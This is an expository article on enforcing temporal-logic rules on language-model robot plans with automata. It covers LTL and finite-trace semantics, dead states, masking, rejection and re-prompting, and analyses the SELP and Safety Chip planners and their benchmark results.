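# Automaton-Constrained Decoding of Language-Model Action Sequences

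## How a language model's plan can be checked against a rule

Automaton-constrained decoding makes a language model's output follow a formal rule about the order of events. A developer writes the rule in a temporal logic, and a program translates it into an automaton, a small machine of states and transitions. The automaton tracks the text as the model writes it and removes any continuation that would break the rule. The technique is most useful when the text is a plan that another system will carry out, such as a list of rooms for a delivery robot or a series of calls to a bank's software. The main alternative is to let the model write freely and check the result afterwards. Both approaches must split the text into actions and test them against a rule, but they differ in how they handle a failed test.

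### From tokens to actions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program that runs the model then picks a token. It can draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), take the most likely one (greedy decoding), or keep several partial texts and extend the best of them (beam search). It appends the token and repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the text.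 The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

Constrained decoding limits which tokens the program can pick after the model has computed their probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version for formal grammars, in which a parser lists the tokens that may come next and the program removes all others from the distribution. This works with any of the ways of picking just described, but it requires the model's probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time. Anyone using a model through such a service has to check the text after the model has written it.

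Unlike a grammar, which constrains the form of the text, a safety rule for a robot constrains its actions. An action is one step of the plan, such as "go to the ward" or a single tool call, and it usually takes several tokens. In the robot planner from *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an action is the word "Goto" followed by the name of a landmark. The rule can't be tested on "Goto" alone, so a checker must identify where an action ends. A mask over tokens must also account for the actions that a partly written one could still become.

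The checker must also connect actions with the facts that the rule is about. Logicians call these facts atomic propositions, which are statements, such as "the robot is in the ward", that are either true or false at a given moment. A labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the set of propositions that are true in it, and this turns a plan into a trace, a sequence of such sets. In their tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs point out that one journey can give several different traces. An engineer can record the labels whenever they change, in every map cell the robot crosses, or at fixed time intervals. The choice affects safety because a trace that records only the stops will not show whether the robot passes through the ward when it carries out "go to the pharmacy".

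### Rules, goals and finite plans

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Each formula is true or false at a position in a trace.

- $G\,\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ holds at this position and at every later one.
- $F\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is true if $\varphi$ holds at this position or at some later one.
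- $\varphi\;U\;\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every position before that.
- $X\,\varphi$ ("next") is true if $\varphi$ holds at the following position.

"Until" and "next" are the only temporal operators needed, since $F\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\text{true}\;U\;\varphi$ and $G\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg F\,\neg\varphi$. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that needs "until". The formula $F(\text{kitchen} \wedge F\,\text{office})$ requires a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office, but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies it. Ruling out the early office visit requires adding $(\neg\text{office})\;U\;\text{kitchen}$.

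For enforcement, the most important distinction among formulas is between safety rules and goals. A formula is a safety rule if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give two examples: the level of a water tank should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once opened, should stay open for at least three seconds. A formula is a goal, or co-safe, if every trace that satisfies it has a finite good prefix, after which no continuation can violate it. For example, if the robot has to visit the ward at some point, any prefix that includes a visit to the ward is good. Some requirements belong to neither class, such as "after every visit to the store room, the robot eventually visits the washroom". If the trace is infinite,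 no finite prefix can determine whether the robot meets this requirement, because it may still visit the washroom later and may also return to the store room.

LTL was made for systems that run forever, so its formulas are usually interpreted over infinite traces. A Büchi automaton, the usual machine for such traces, accepts a trace if its run passes through an accepting state infinitely often, which no one can observe in a twelve-step plan. There are two ways around this. One is to allow only co-safe formulas, whose good prefixes an ordinary finite automaton can recognise. Wu and colleagues do this, but *To Explore or Not to Explore* (2022) notes that the usual syntax for co-safe formulas excludes "always". The other is to keep the operators and define them on finite traces.

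This second logic is called LTL$_f$, and each of its formulas has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses such an automaton to monitor robot plans. The automaton begins in a start state, moves to exactly one next state for each set of propositions it reads, and accepts the plan if the run ends in an accepting state. Some formulas mean something different on finite traces than on infinite ones. For example, $G\,F\,\text{kitchen}$ requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever on an infinite trace, but only to end in the kitchen on a finite one, because at the last position "eventually" has no later position to refer to.

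In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula (*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, 2023). But the rules people write for robots are mostly short and repetitive. Menghi and colleagues distilled 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications with them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) takes part of its template library from these patterns.

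### The hospital robot

Suppose that a robot carries supplies around a hospital where one store room is contaminated. Once the robot has entered the store room, it must never afterwards enter the ward. In LTL:

$$G(\text{store} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{ward})$$

The inner part, $G\,\neg\text{ward}$, means "no ward from here on". The arrow requires this only if the robot is in the store room now, and the outer $G$ applies this conditional rule at every position of the plan. The formula follows a pattern that Menghi and colleagues call future avoidance, in which an event triggers a permanent ban.

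Its automaton has three states. The robot is in one room at a time, so there are only three kinds of stop to consider.

| Current state | Next stop: store room | Next stop: ward | Any other stop | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store not yet visited (start) | Store visited | Store not yet visited | Store not yet visited | Yes |
| Store visited | Store visited | Dead | Store visited | Yes |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead | No |

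The plan "go to the ward, go to the store room, go to the washroom" passes. The first action leaves the automaton in its start state, the second moves it to "store visited", and the third leaves it in that state, which is accepting. The plan "go to the store room, go to the washroom, go to the ward" visits the same rooms in a different order and fails. The first action moves the automaton to "store visited", and the second leaves it there because the formula has no proposition for being clean. The third moves it to the dead state, after which no further actions can make the plan pass.

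The check takes very little memory or computation while the plan is running. The program stores one state and looks up one table entry per action, without rereading the plan.

### Dead states

A dead state is a state from which no continuation of the plan reaches an accepting state. "Not accepting" is a weaker condition, as De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) make precise in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. They give a formula one of four values at each point of a trace:

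- temporarily true: the trace satisfies the formula so far, but some continuation would violate it;
- temporarily false: the trace does not satisfy the formula yet, but some continuation would;
- permanently true: the trace satisfies it and every continuation will;
- permanently false: the trace violates it and so will every continuation.

The hospital rule starts out temporarily true and can only change to permanently false. A goal such as $F\,\text{ward}$ starts out temporarily false and becomes permanently true when the robot reaches the ward. Only the permanently false states are dead. To find them, one searches backwards along the transitions from the accepting states, and any state the search doesn't reach is dead. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if one marks as accepting every state that can reach an accepting state, the new automaton accepts exactly the plan prefixes that the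 model could still complete correctly.

For the hospital rule alone this adds nothing. The robot reaches the dead state at the very moment it breaks the rule, so "accept prefixes that have not yet broken a rule" and "accept only prefixes that can still be completed" give the same verdicts. The two tests come apart as soon as the robot also has a job to do. Suppose it must deliver medicine to the ward, so that the specification becomes

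$$G(\text{store} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{ward}) \;\wedge\; F\,\text{ward}$$

and the model begins its plan with "go to the store room". No rule is broken at this point. The robot has not entered the ward after the store room, and an unfinished delivery is nothing unusual after one step. Yet the plan is already lost, because the delivery requires a visit to the ward and the safety rule now forbids one for good. The automaton for the combined specification has four states. In its start state the robot has visited neither room. A trip to the ward leads to an accepting state, and a later trip to the store room to a second accepting state. A trip to the store room before the ward leads straight to the dead state, as does a return to the ward after the store room.

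A checker that ran separate automata for the rule and the goal would miss this, since neither automaton would be in a dead state. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the same problem in a booking process. A customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and a ticket and a cancellation exclude each other. If the customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels, each constraint can still be satisfied on its own, but they can't all be satisfied together. They therefore run a monitor for each constraint and a global one for all of them, which detects the conflict immediately. However, the combined automaton can be much larger than the separate ones. For ten rules like the hospital one, each about a different pair of rooms, the separate automata have two live states each, while the combined one can have up to 1,024 live states plus the dead one.

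Even the combined automaton can miss dead ends, because it encodes the specification but not the layout of the building. If the only door out of a corridor opens into the ward, a robot that has been in the store room can no longer satisfy the specification once it enters that corridor, although the automaton still shows a live state. Roboticists therefore combine the automaton with a model of the environment and look for dead ends in the combination. Alshiekh and colleagues work this out for a water tank that holds 100 litres. Inflow can reach two litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their program computes that it must block the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres. The model can be coarse, provided it includes everything that could really happen.

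### Where to intervene, and how

An enforcement program can consult the automaton at each token, at each action or once the plan is finished. Checking at each token lets the program act before the token is chosen, but it requires the model's probabilities. Checking at each action requires only the text. After the model writes an action such as "go to the ward", the program moves the automaton one step and checks whether the new state is dead. If a system executes each action as soon as the model writes it, this check is also the last chance to prevent harm.

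Checking a finished plan is simplest. The program runs the automaton over the whole plan and checks whether the last state is accepting. It does not need to identify dead states, because no more actions will follow. But the model may have written forty more actions after the second one made success impossible, and this method works only if no action is carried out until the plan is complete. In the other two arrangements, the program must also treat stopping as a choice and permit it only in an accepting state. Otherwise, under the delivery goal, a model could write "go to the pharmacy" and stop without entering a dead state, even though the medicine has not been delivered.

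When the automaton rules something out, there are four possible responses. The first is masking: the program sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero before the model chooses, and rescales the rest. If $m(v)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are

$$p'(v) = \frac{m(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}$$

In the three-token example, masking the likeliest token raises the other two from 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.73 and 0.27. If the mask removes every token, the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), which applies the same formula to the actions of a trained agent, uses a default behaviour in that case. The stricter test for prefixes ensures that the specification alone never removes every choice, because from any state that is not dead, the plan can either end at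 once or move to another state that is not dead. A mask that removes only immediate violations gives no such guarantee. After "go to the store room", it would let the delivery robot keep moving among harmless rooms with no permitted way to finish.

The other responses come after the model has proposed an action or plan. The simplest is to reject and resample, where the program discards a forbidden proposal and draws again from the same probabilities. If one proposal in ten is acceptable, this takes ten attempts on average. Resampling does not help with greedy decoding, because the model produces the same text every time. Even under the same rule, rejecting whole plans can give the permitted plans different probabilities than masking step by step does.

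In re-prompting, the program rejects the proposal and adds an explanation of the error to the model's input. The explanation may make a good second attempt much more likely but does not guarantee one, so the program needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. In correction, the program avoids waiting for another attempt by replacing the forbidden action or plan with a permitted one itself. The replacement satisfies the specification by construction, but whether it still serves the user depends on how much of the user's purpose the specification contains; for example, a robot that never moves satisfies the hospital rule.

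Checks that act before or after a proposal predate language-model planners. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, Alshiekh and colleagues used a program called a shield, which either lists the safe actions before the agent chooses or overrides an unsafe choice afterward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that offers both forms. The first masks the agent's unsafe actions, but permits the least risky one if none is safe enough. The second replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback selected by the user, such as braking.

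## SELP: masking forbidden actions while a robot plan is being written

SELP (Safe Efficient LLM Planner) masks forbidden actions while a language model writes a robot plan. Wu and colleagues developed it at Purdue University, and it was a finalist for the best paper award at the robotics conference ICRA 2025. The system has a translator that turns the user's command into an LTL formula, a decoder that holds the plan to that formula, and a planner model fine-tuned on examples of fast plans. Only the decoder does the masking, so SELP's overall results combine the effects of masking and fine-tuning.

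### From a command to an automaton

Wu and colleagues illustrate the system with a drone in a four-storey building. The user asks it to visit every room on the second and fourth floors, seven in all, and adds five rules:

- If it visits the red room, it must visit the green and black rooms later.
- Once it has visited the blue room, it can never visit the black or orange room.
- It must not visit the black room before the orange room.
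- If it visits the green room, it can visit either the purple or the blue room, but not both.
- Straight after the black room, it must go to the cyan or the white room.

The translator samples many candidate formulas and keeps the meaning that most of them share. The resulting specification joins the task and the rules with "and". The task is a conjunction of goals, $F\,\text{orange} \wedge F\,\text{green} \wedge \dots$, with one term for each room. The ban on visiting the black room too early becomes $(\neg\text{black})\;U\;\text{orange}$. The rule about the green room takes more work. With outer brackets that the printed version omits, it is

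$$G\big(\text{green} \rightarrow ((F\,\text{purple} \oplus F\,\text{blue}) \vee (G\,\neg\text{purple} \wedge G\,\neg\text{blue}))\big)$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two holds. The formula restricts only what the drone does from the green room onwards. If the rule covered the whole plan, the task would be impossible, because the drone has to visit all three rooms.

A program then compiles the whole formula into one Büchi automaton, which accepts a plan when its run reaches an accepting state.

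As with the hospital delivery, a plan can become impossible to complete before it breaks a rule. GPT-4, working without an automaton, planned the route yellow, red, green, purple, black, white, orange, blue. The first visible mistake is at the fifth stop, where the drone enters the black room before the orange one. But the combined automaton was already in a dead state after the third stop, meaning the plan could no longer succeed. The drone had entered the green room before visiting the purple or blue room. The task still required both, and the rule now allowed only one. SELP's plan also begins with yellow and red, but continues with purple, orange, green, black, white and blue, and satisfies every rule.

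### Propose, test, remove, resample

At each step the planner's input consists of a description of the building, the user's command and the actions chosen so far. The automaton is in the state $q_{i-1}$ that those actions led to. SELP then chooses the next action as follows:

1. The model generates a complete action string $a_i$, such as "Goto A_landmark".
2. The program looks up the state that this action leads to, $q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, a_i)$, where $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function.
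3. If $q_i$ is not a dead state, the program keeps the action and goes on to the next step of the plan.
4. If $q_i$ is a dead state, the program sets the probability of $a_i$ to zero, rescales the other probabilities and has the model sample again. The automaton stays in $q_{i-1}$.

In the paper's numerical example, a drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. After the word "Goto", the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for all other landmarks. The model samples A, but this would move the automaton to a dead state, so the program removes A and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.25. B now has 0.76, D has 0.16 and the others share 0.08. The model then samples B, which does not lead to a dead state.

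Wu and colleagues call this constrained decoding, but the program tests only the action the model proposes and masks it only if it fails. The procedure therefore lies between a full mask computed in advance and post-hoc rejection. It tests only finished proposals, as post-hoc rejection does, but like a full mask it needs access to the model's probabilities and keeps the model from proposing the same forbidden action twice in one step.

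The choice of method does not change the probability of selecting each action. Let $Z$ be the total probability of the permitted actions. Removing forbidden actions does not change the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so each permitted action $v$ is selected with probability $p(v)/Z$, as with a full mask. In the example, the model can reach B directly, with probability 0.19, or after a rejected A, with probability 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57, for a total of 0.76. Resampling from unchanged probabilities until an action passes would also give 0.76 for this one action.

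The methods do differ in how many tests they need. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) analyse the same procedure for single tokens in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, where they call it adaptive rejection sampling. A forbidden item $x$ comes up before any permitted one with probability $p(x)/(p(x)+Z)$, and the expected number of rejections is the sum of these probabilities over all forbidden items. If A is the only forbidden landmark, that number is 0.75, so the program makes 1.75 tests on average. Plain resampling would need $1/Z = 4$. A full mask would test every landmark once, so it would need twelve tests in a building with twelve rooms.

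Adaptive rejection sampling is never slower than a full mask, because the program can reject each forbidden item at most once. It saves the most time when the model seldom proposes anything forbidden. Lipkin and colleagues designed their method for slow tests over vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, where it can save a great deal of time. It would save less in SELP, where the test is a quick lookup over a dozen or so actions.

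The example treats each landmark's name as one token, but a real name may take several, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how the program removes one full name without affecting others that begin the same way. They also describe a test for each action but none for ending the plan, so a plan might still stop too early.

### The drone and tabletop tests

Wu and colleagues built two sets of tasks because existing ones were either simple or relied mostly on common sense about household routines. In DroneNav, a simulated drone visits a set of rooms in any order the rules allow, in a building with three or four floors and twelve rooms. In TabletopManip, a simulated robot arm moves coloured blocks from four racks into boxes, also under rules about the order. Tasks in both sets have one to five rules and several valid solutions. Each set has 500 test items across 100 layouts that were not in the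 planner's training data.

The automata for these tasks are large, averaging 354 states and about 21,200 transitions for the drone, and 338 states and about 26,300 transitions for the arm. Much of this size comes from the freedom to visit rooms in any order. To detect when a seven-room tour is complete, an automaton must distinguish $2^7 = 128$ combinations of visited rooms, and rules can add to that count.

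The planner is Llama2-7b, a small open model from 2023. An automaton can separate valid plans from invalid ones but not fast plans from slow ones, so Wu and colleagues trained the model to produce fast plans. For each training task, a program searched the automaton for action sequences that satisfy the specification, ran them in the simulator and kept the fastest. The model learned to reproduce these plans from about 37,000 examples for the drone and 29,000 for the arm. In the seven-room example above, the drone needed 360 seconds with the trained planner and 552 seconds with the untrained one, with the mask applied in both cases.

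Wu and colleagues compared SELP with several other planners, including Safety Chip, which re-prompts the model whenever an automaton rejects an action, and a brute-force search that looks for a valid path through the automaton without a language model. Each table cell gives the drone result, then the tabletop result.

| Planner | Safe plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Execution time (time steps) | Planning time (seconds) |
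|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELP | 95.2 / 93.6 | 100.0 / 99.4 | 581.9 / 805.2 | 6.4 / 7.6 |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4 / 73.2 | 91.8 / 86.2 | 771.5 / 819.7 | 28.1 / 52.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6 / 30.8 | 78.2 / 66.0 | 725.4 / 877.5 | 2.2 / 4.1 |
| Brute-force search | 84.6 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 74.0 | 762.3 / 930.0 | 140.7 / 138.5 |

A plan counts as safe here only if it satisfies the whole specification, including the task, so a planner that runs out of time is scored as failing to produce a safe plan even though it has broken no rule. The brute-force search failed only in this way. Its safety and completion rates are identical, so every plan it found was valid, and its failures were tasks on which it had found no plan after 300 seconds. The difference between the completion rate and the safety rate is a better measure of broken rules, since it counts plans that completed the task but violated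 a constraint. This difference is 40.6 points on the drone tasks and 35.2 on the tabletop tasks for GPT-4 alone, compared with 4.8 and 5.8 for SELP.

Even those small figures are puzzling, because SELP's mask is supposed to make violations impossible. Timeouts can't explain the drone failures, since SELP completed every drone task. Some of the formulas must have been wrong. In a separate test, the translator produced the right formula for 98.0% of drone commands and 95.2% of tabletop commands. If it made errors at the same rate here, mistranslation would account for at most 2 of the 4.8 percentage points on the drone tasks. Wu and colleagues do not report what caused the rest. One possible cause is a plan that ended before meeting a requirement, such as the visit that must follow the black room.

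The execution times are also hard to compare, because each planner's average covers only its own safe plans. Wu and colleagues report that SELP is 19.8% more efficient than the best earlier planner, based on 581.9 time steps against GPT-4's 725.4. But GPT-4 produced a safe plan for little more than a third of the drone tasks, and these were probably among the easier ones. SELP's advantage might well be larger if both were measured on the same tasks.

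Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, object that SELP needs a formal specification for each task and that Wu and colleagues evaluated it only on short tasks in simulation. Wu and colleagues did fly some of the plans on a real drone, but they took all their measurements in the simulator. They also did not test SELP over a long working session, whereas Bajrami and colleagues tested their own models on 100 commands in a row.

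### Separating the mask from the training

Wu and colleagues also ran SELP once without its mask and once without its training on fast plans. Together with the results for full SELP and plain Llama2-7b, these runs cover all four combinations of mask and training for one model. As before, the drone figure comes first.

| Llama2-7b planner | Safe plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Execution time (time steps) | Planning time (seconds) |
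|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no mask | 5.2 / 3.0 | 41.8 / 19.0 | 787.9 / 870.7 | 1.2 / 3.3 |
| Mask only | 77.8 / 81.4 | 84.6 / 87.0 | 968.0 / 878.5 | 10.1 / 11.9 |
| Training only | 80.8 / 69.6 | 95.4 / 88.4 | 541.0 / 816.9 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Training and mask (SELP) | 95.2 / 93.6 | 100.0 / 99.4 | 581.9 / 805.2 | 6.4 / 7.6 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that masking works. Masking raises the safety rate of an almost useless planner from 5.2% to 77.8% on the drone tasks and from 3.0% to 81.4% on the tabletop tasks. With SELP's trained planner, it raises the rate from 80.8% to 95.2% on the drone tasks and from 69.6% to 93.6% on the tabletop tasks, which removes about three quarters of the safety failures in each domain.

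The mask also about doubles the time the trained planner needs to write a plan. The translator samples 200 candidate formulas for every command, and Wu and colleagues do not state whether the reported planning times include this sampling or the construction of the automaton.

The mask's effect on plan quality is harder to judge. Drone plans from the trained model run 7% faster without the mask, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the way masking changes the model's probabilities. The difference could also arise because the two averages cover different sets of tasks. With the mask, the planner solves an extra 14.4% of the tasks, and if these are the hard ones, their plans will be long. If the tasks solved without the mask take just as long with it, the additional plans would need to average about 811 time steps to explain the whole difference. That is long but not implausible, given that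 plans from Safety Chip average 771.5. On the tabletop, plans with the mask are slightly faster.

For the untrained model, the mask improves safety but not efficiency. The model's safe drone plans average 968 time steps, the longest of any planner in the comparison, including the blind search. The model also fails to complete 15.4% of the drone tasks. A mask keeps a weak planner away from dead ends but can still let it wander among the permitted rooms.

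Some of the benefit of training carries over to other kinds of task. Wu and colleagues trained one planner on tabletop plans and tested it on drone tasks, then trained another on drone plans and tested it on tabletop tasks. With the mask, the safety rates were 86.6% for the drone and 87.2% for the tabletop arm. Both rates are higher than without training but lower than with training on the domain being tested.

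### How fair is the comparison with Safety Chip?

SELP's main result is that it beat Safety Chip in safety by 10.8 points on the drone tasks and 20.4 on the tabletop tasks. The difference between masking and re-prompting may not explain the whole lead, because the two systems also used different models and training. Safety Chip, which Yang, Raman and colleagues introduced in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), relies entirely on prompts, and in this comparison it used GPT-4 without further training. SELP used a much smaller model trained on tens of thousands of good plans from the same domain.

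Without that advantage, the untrained version of SELP has mixed results against Safety Chip. It scores lower on the drone tasks, 77.8% to 84.4%, but higher on the tabletop tasks, 81.4% to 73.2%. With 500 tasks in each domain, the standard error of these differences is about 2.5 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Most of the deficit on the drone tasks comes from unfinished jobs. Plans that finished the job but broke a rule made up 6.8% of the total for untrained SELP and 7.4% for Safety Chip on the drone tasks, and 5.6% and 13.0% on the tabletop tasks.

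Safety Chip's plans run faster than SELP's in both domains, averaging 771.5 time steps against 968.0 for the drone and 819.7 against 878.5 for the arm. This fits one of Yang and colleagues' arguments for re-prompting, which is that masking alone gives the model no information about what was wrong. But Safety Chip also used GPT-4, by far the stronger model, which could explain the faster plans just as well.

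The untrained SELP plans much faster than Safety Chip, taking 10.1 and 11.9 seconds against 28.1 and 52.3. Some of this gap could be due to the models and the computers they ran on, but masking also slows planning less when each system is compared with its own model working alone. Safety Chip takes almost 13 times as long as GPT-4 does to write a plan in one go. With the mask, the untrained Llama planner takes about 8 times as long on the drone tasks and 4 times as long on the tabletop, and the trained planner takes about twice as long.

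The planners also had different limits. Most had 300 seconds per task, but because GPT-4 was expensive, Wu and colleagues limited it to 30 prompts instead. This limit presumably applied to Safety Chip, which has to prompt GPT-4 repeatedly. A plan for sixteen blocks needs at least sixteen actions, so if each action takes one prompt, at most fourteen prompts remain for corrections. Safety Chip may have failed some tasks because it ran out of prompts.

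The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a mask can bring a weak open model to roughly the safety level of GPT-4 with re-prompting. The masked model plans in less time, but its plans take longer to carry out. The experiment doesn't show which method is better for a given model, because Wu and colleagues did not run both on the same one. They could have done so with Llama2-7b, whose probabilities the program can read.

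The brute-force search never produced an invalid plan, and with unlimited time it would have solved every solvable task. So in SELP, the automaton ensures that plans are valid, while the language model mainly saves time, both in finding a plan and in carrying it out.

Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Meta-Ctrl*. They kept the automata fixed and changed only how the planner chose among the permitted actions. They used Llama 3 8B on tasks from two benchmarks of simulated household work, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. For each benchmark, the planner had to write either a sequence of actions or a sequence of intermediate goals.

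| Success rate (%) | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, goals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Search of the automaton, no model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Model with mask | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Model with look-ahead | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |

Masking does much better than the model alone in every column, but it beats the search in only two of the four. Look-ahead, which in this version weights each permitted action by the share of possible continuations that would still satisfy the automaton, beats masking in three. A mask treats an action with one remaining route to success the same as an action with thousands. SELP's mask has this weakness too, since it checks only whether some path to acceptance exists. The tasks here, however, were small enough to search completely. On SELP's own tasks, the search often ran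 out of time, and the model made a larger difference.

### Planners trained with a verifier

Llama2-7b and GPT-4 both date from 2023, and much better planners now exist. In 2026, a group led from the University of Notre Dame published two studies of planners that learn to respect rules during training and then write their plans without a mask. The group stated its tasks in PDDL3, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL3 problem lists when each action is possible, what the action changes, the goal, and any rules the whole plan must follow. For example, a rule may forbid the robot from ever placing a block on a fragile one.

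*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models in two stages. The models first imitated plans that a formal verifier had approved. They then wrote their own plans and were rewarded according to the verifier's result, with the lowest reward for unreadable output and the highest for a safe plan that reached the goal. Qwen3-14B, an open model about twice the size of SELP's planner, solved at most 2% of new problems before training and an average of 95.5% across four domains afterward. Safety violations fell to between 0 and 2%, depending on the domain. The success rate is almost the same as SELP's, but the tasks are not comparable, partly because the rules in each domain followed a common set that the model had seen in training, whereas a SELP user can write a new combination of rules for every command.

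The later study, *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), reported lower success but even fewer violations. It applied similar training to three models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The models solved 70.5%, 74.0% and 76.0% of the test problems, and at most 0.5% of their plans broke a safety rule. The violation rate depended heavily on the training examples. When the smallest model had learned only from plans for problems without rules, 80.0% of its goal-reaching plans broke one, compared with 0.8% when it had learned from problems where the rule made the obvious plan unacceptable.

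Two general-purpose models did much worse on the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.0%, but both had to answer without written reasoning, so these figures probably understate what they can do. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in a set they had made especially complex, taking about 100 seconds per problem. The two classical search programs they tried solved between 15% and 65% of the problems in each domain within 300 seconds.

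Most of the remaining failures in both studies have little to do with safety rules. In SLoSa, between 18% and 25% of the trained models' plans contained an impossible action, such as picking up a block with another block on top of it. The verifier stops at such an error without checking the safety rules, so the low violation rates do not cover these plans. To prevent these errors, a mask would need an automaton that tracks the state of the world as well as the user's rules, as in Meta-Ctrl. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used this approach on another household benchmark and raised the share of plans that run to the end from 1% to 100%.

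Training makes violations rare but doesn't rule them out. Both studies re-prompted the model when the verifier rejected a plan, and neither tried adding a mask. With re-prompting, Fan and colleagues raised the success rate of their trained Qwen3-14B from 95.5% to 97.5%, averaging 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model reached only 25.0%, averaging 4.13 attempts. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-8B, where up to three rounds of correction brought the trained planner to 77.5% and the untrained one to 0.5%.

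## Safety Chip: rejecting a forbidden step and asking again

Safety Chip checks each action after a language model writes it, so it works even when a developer can't retrain the model or mask its output tokens. If an action would break a rule, Safety Chip discards it, adds an explanation of the error to the model's input and asks for another. Yang and colleagues at Brown University designed the system as a module for existing robot planners.

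### Why the rules sit outside the model

Yang and colleagues argue against relying on rules written into the prompt, because a language model's output is probabilistic and the model can follow a rule in one run and break it in the next. Models also follow rules less reliably as the number of rules grows, and a long list can distract them from the task. Some robot planners already had a separate component, such as an affordance model, which estimates whether an action is possible in the current situation. But these components need training and are hard to adapt to a new building or to one user's wishes.

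An LTL formula needs no training, and an expert can check it before the robot moves. Yang and colleagues were thinking of factories, where standards such as ISO 61508 govern the safety of electronic control systems, but they do not claim that Safety Chip meets that standard. A language model drafts the formulas and an expert approves them, because even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one.

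Yang and colleagues also wanted people to be able to question the module. In their earlier workshop version, a user could ask whether the robot would go to the kitchen before the bathroom. The planner wrote a complete plan without carrying it out, the program ran the plan through the automaton, and a language model described any violation in words. The conference version keeps only the queries that the program sends when the planner proposes a forbidden action.

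### One rejected action

Yang and colleagues give a full record of one run, in which a Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. These are some of them:

- The robot must not go to the bedside table before the bookshelf.
- It must turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book.
- If it has been in the hallway, it must later go to the statue.
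- If it has put the book on the bookshelf, it must later go to the television and put the mail on the office table.
- It may visit the hallway at most three times.

GPT-4 translates each rule separately. It first picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, and a program matches each phrase to the closest item on a fixed list. GPT-4 then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, and the program puts the objects back. The coffee machine rule becomes

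$$\neg\text{grabbed(book)}\;W\;\text{on(coffee machine)}$$

where $W$ is "weak until". It works like "until", except that the event on the right need never happen. The program joins the ten formulas with "and" and compiles them into one automaton.

The planner, also GPT-4, does not see this list of rules. It writes one action at a time, and after three accepted actions the robot is at the bedside table and has found the book. The next step goes wrong:

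1. GPT-4 proposes "grab book".
2. The program works out how the action would change the propositions. The robot would be holding the book while the coffee machine was still off.
3. This change would put the automaton in a dead state, so the program discards the action before the robot carries it out.
4. The program sends GPT-4 a separate prompt with the ten rules in English, the accepted actions, the rejected one and the truth values of the propositions along the way. GPT-4 replies that the robot has not yet turned on the coffee machine.
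5. The program adds this reply to the planner's input as an error message, and GPT-4 continues from the same point. It now proposes walking to the coffee machine.

The automaton alone determines whether an action is permitted, and the language model only explains the result. A poor explanation can therefore waste an attempt but cannot let a forbidden action through.

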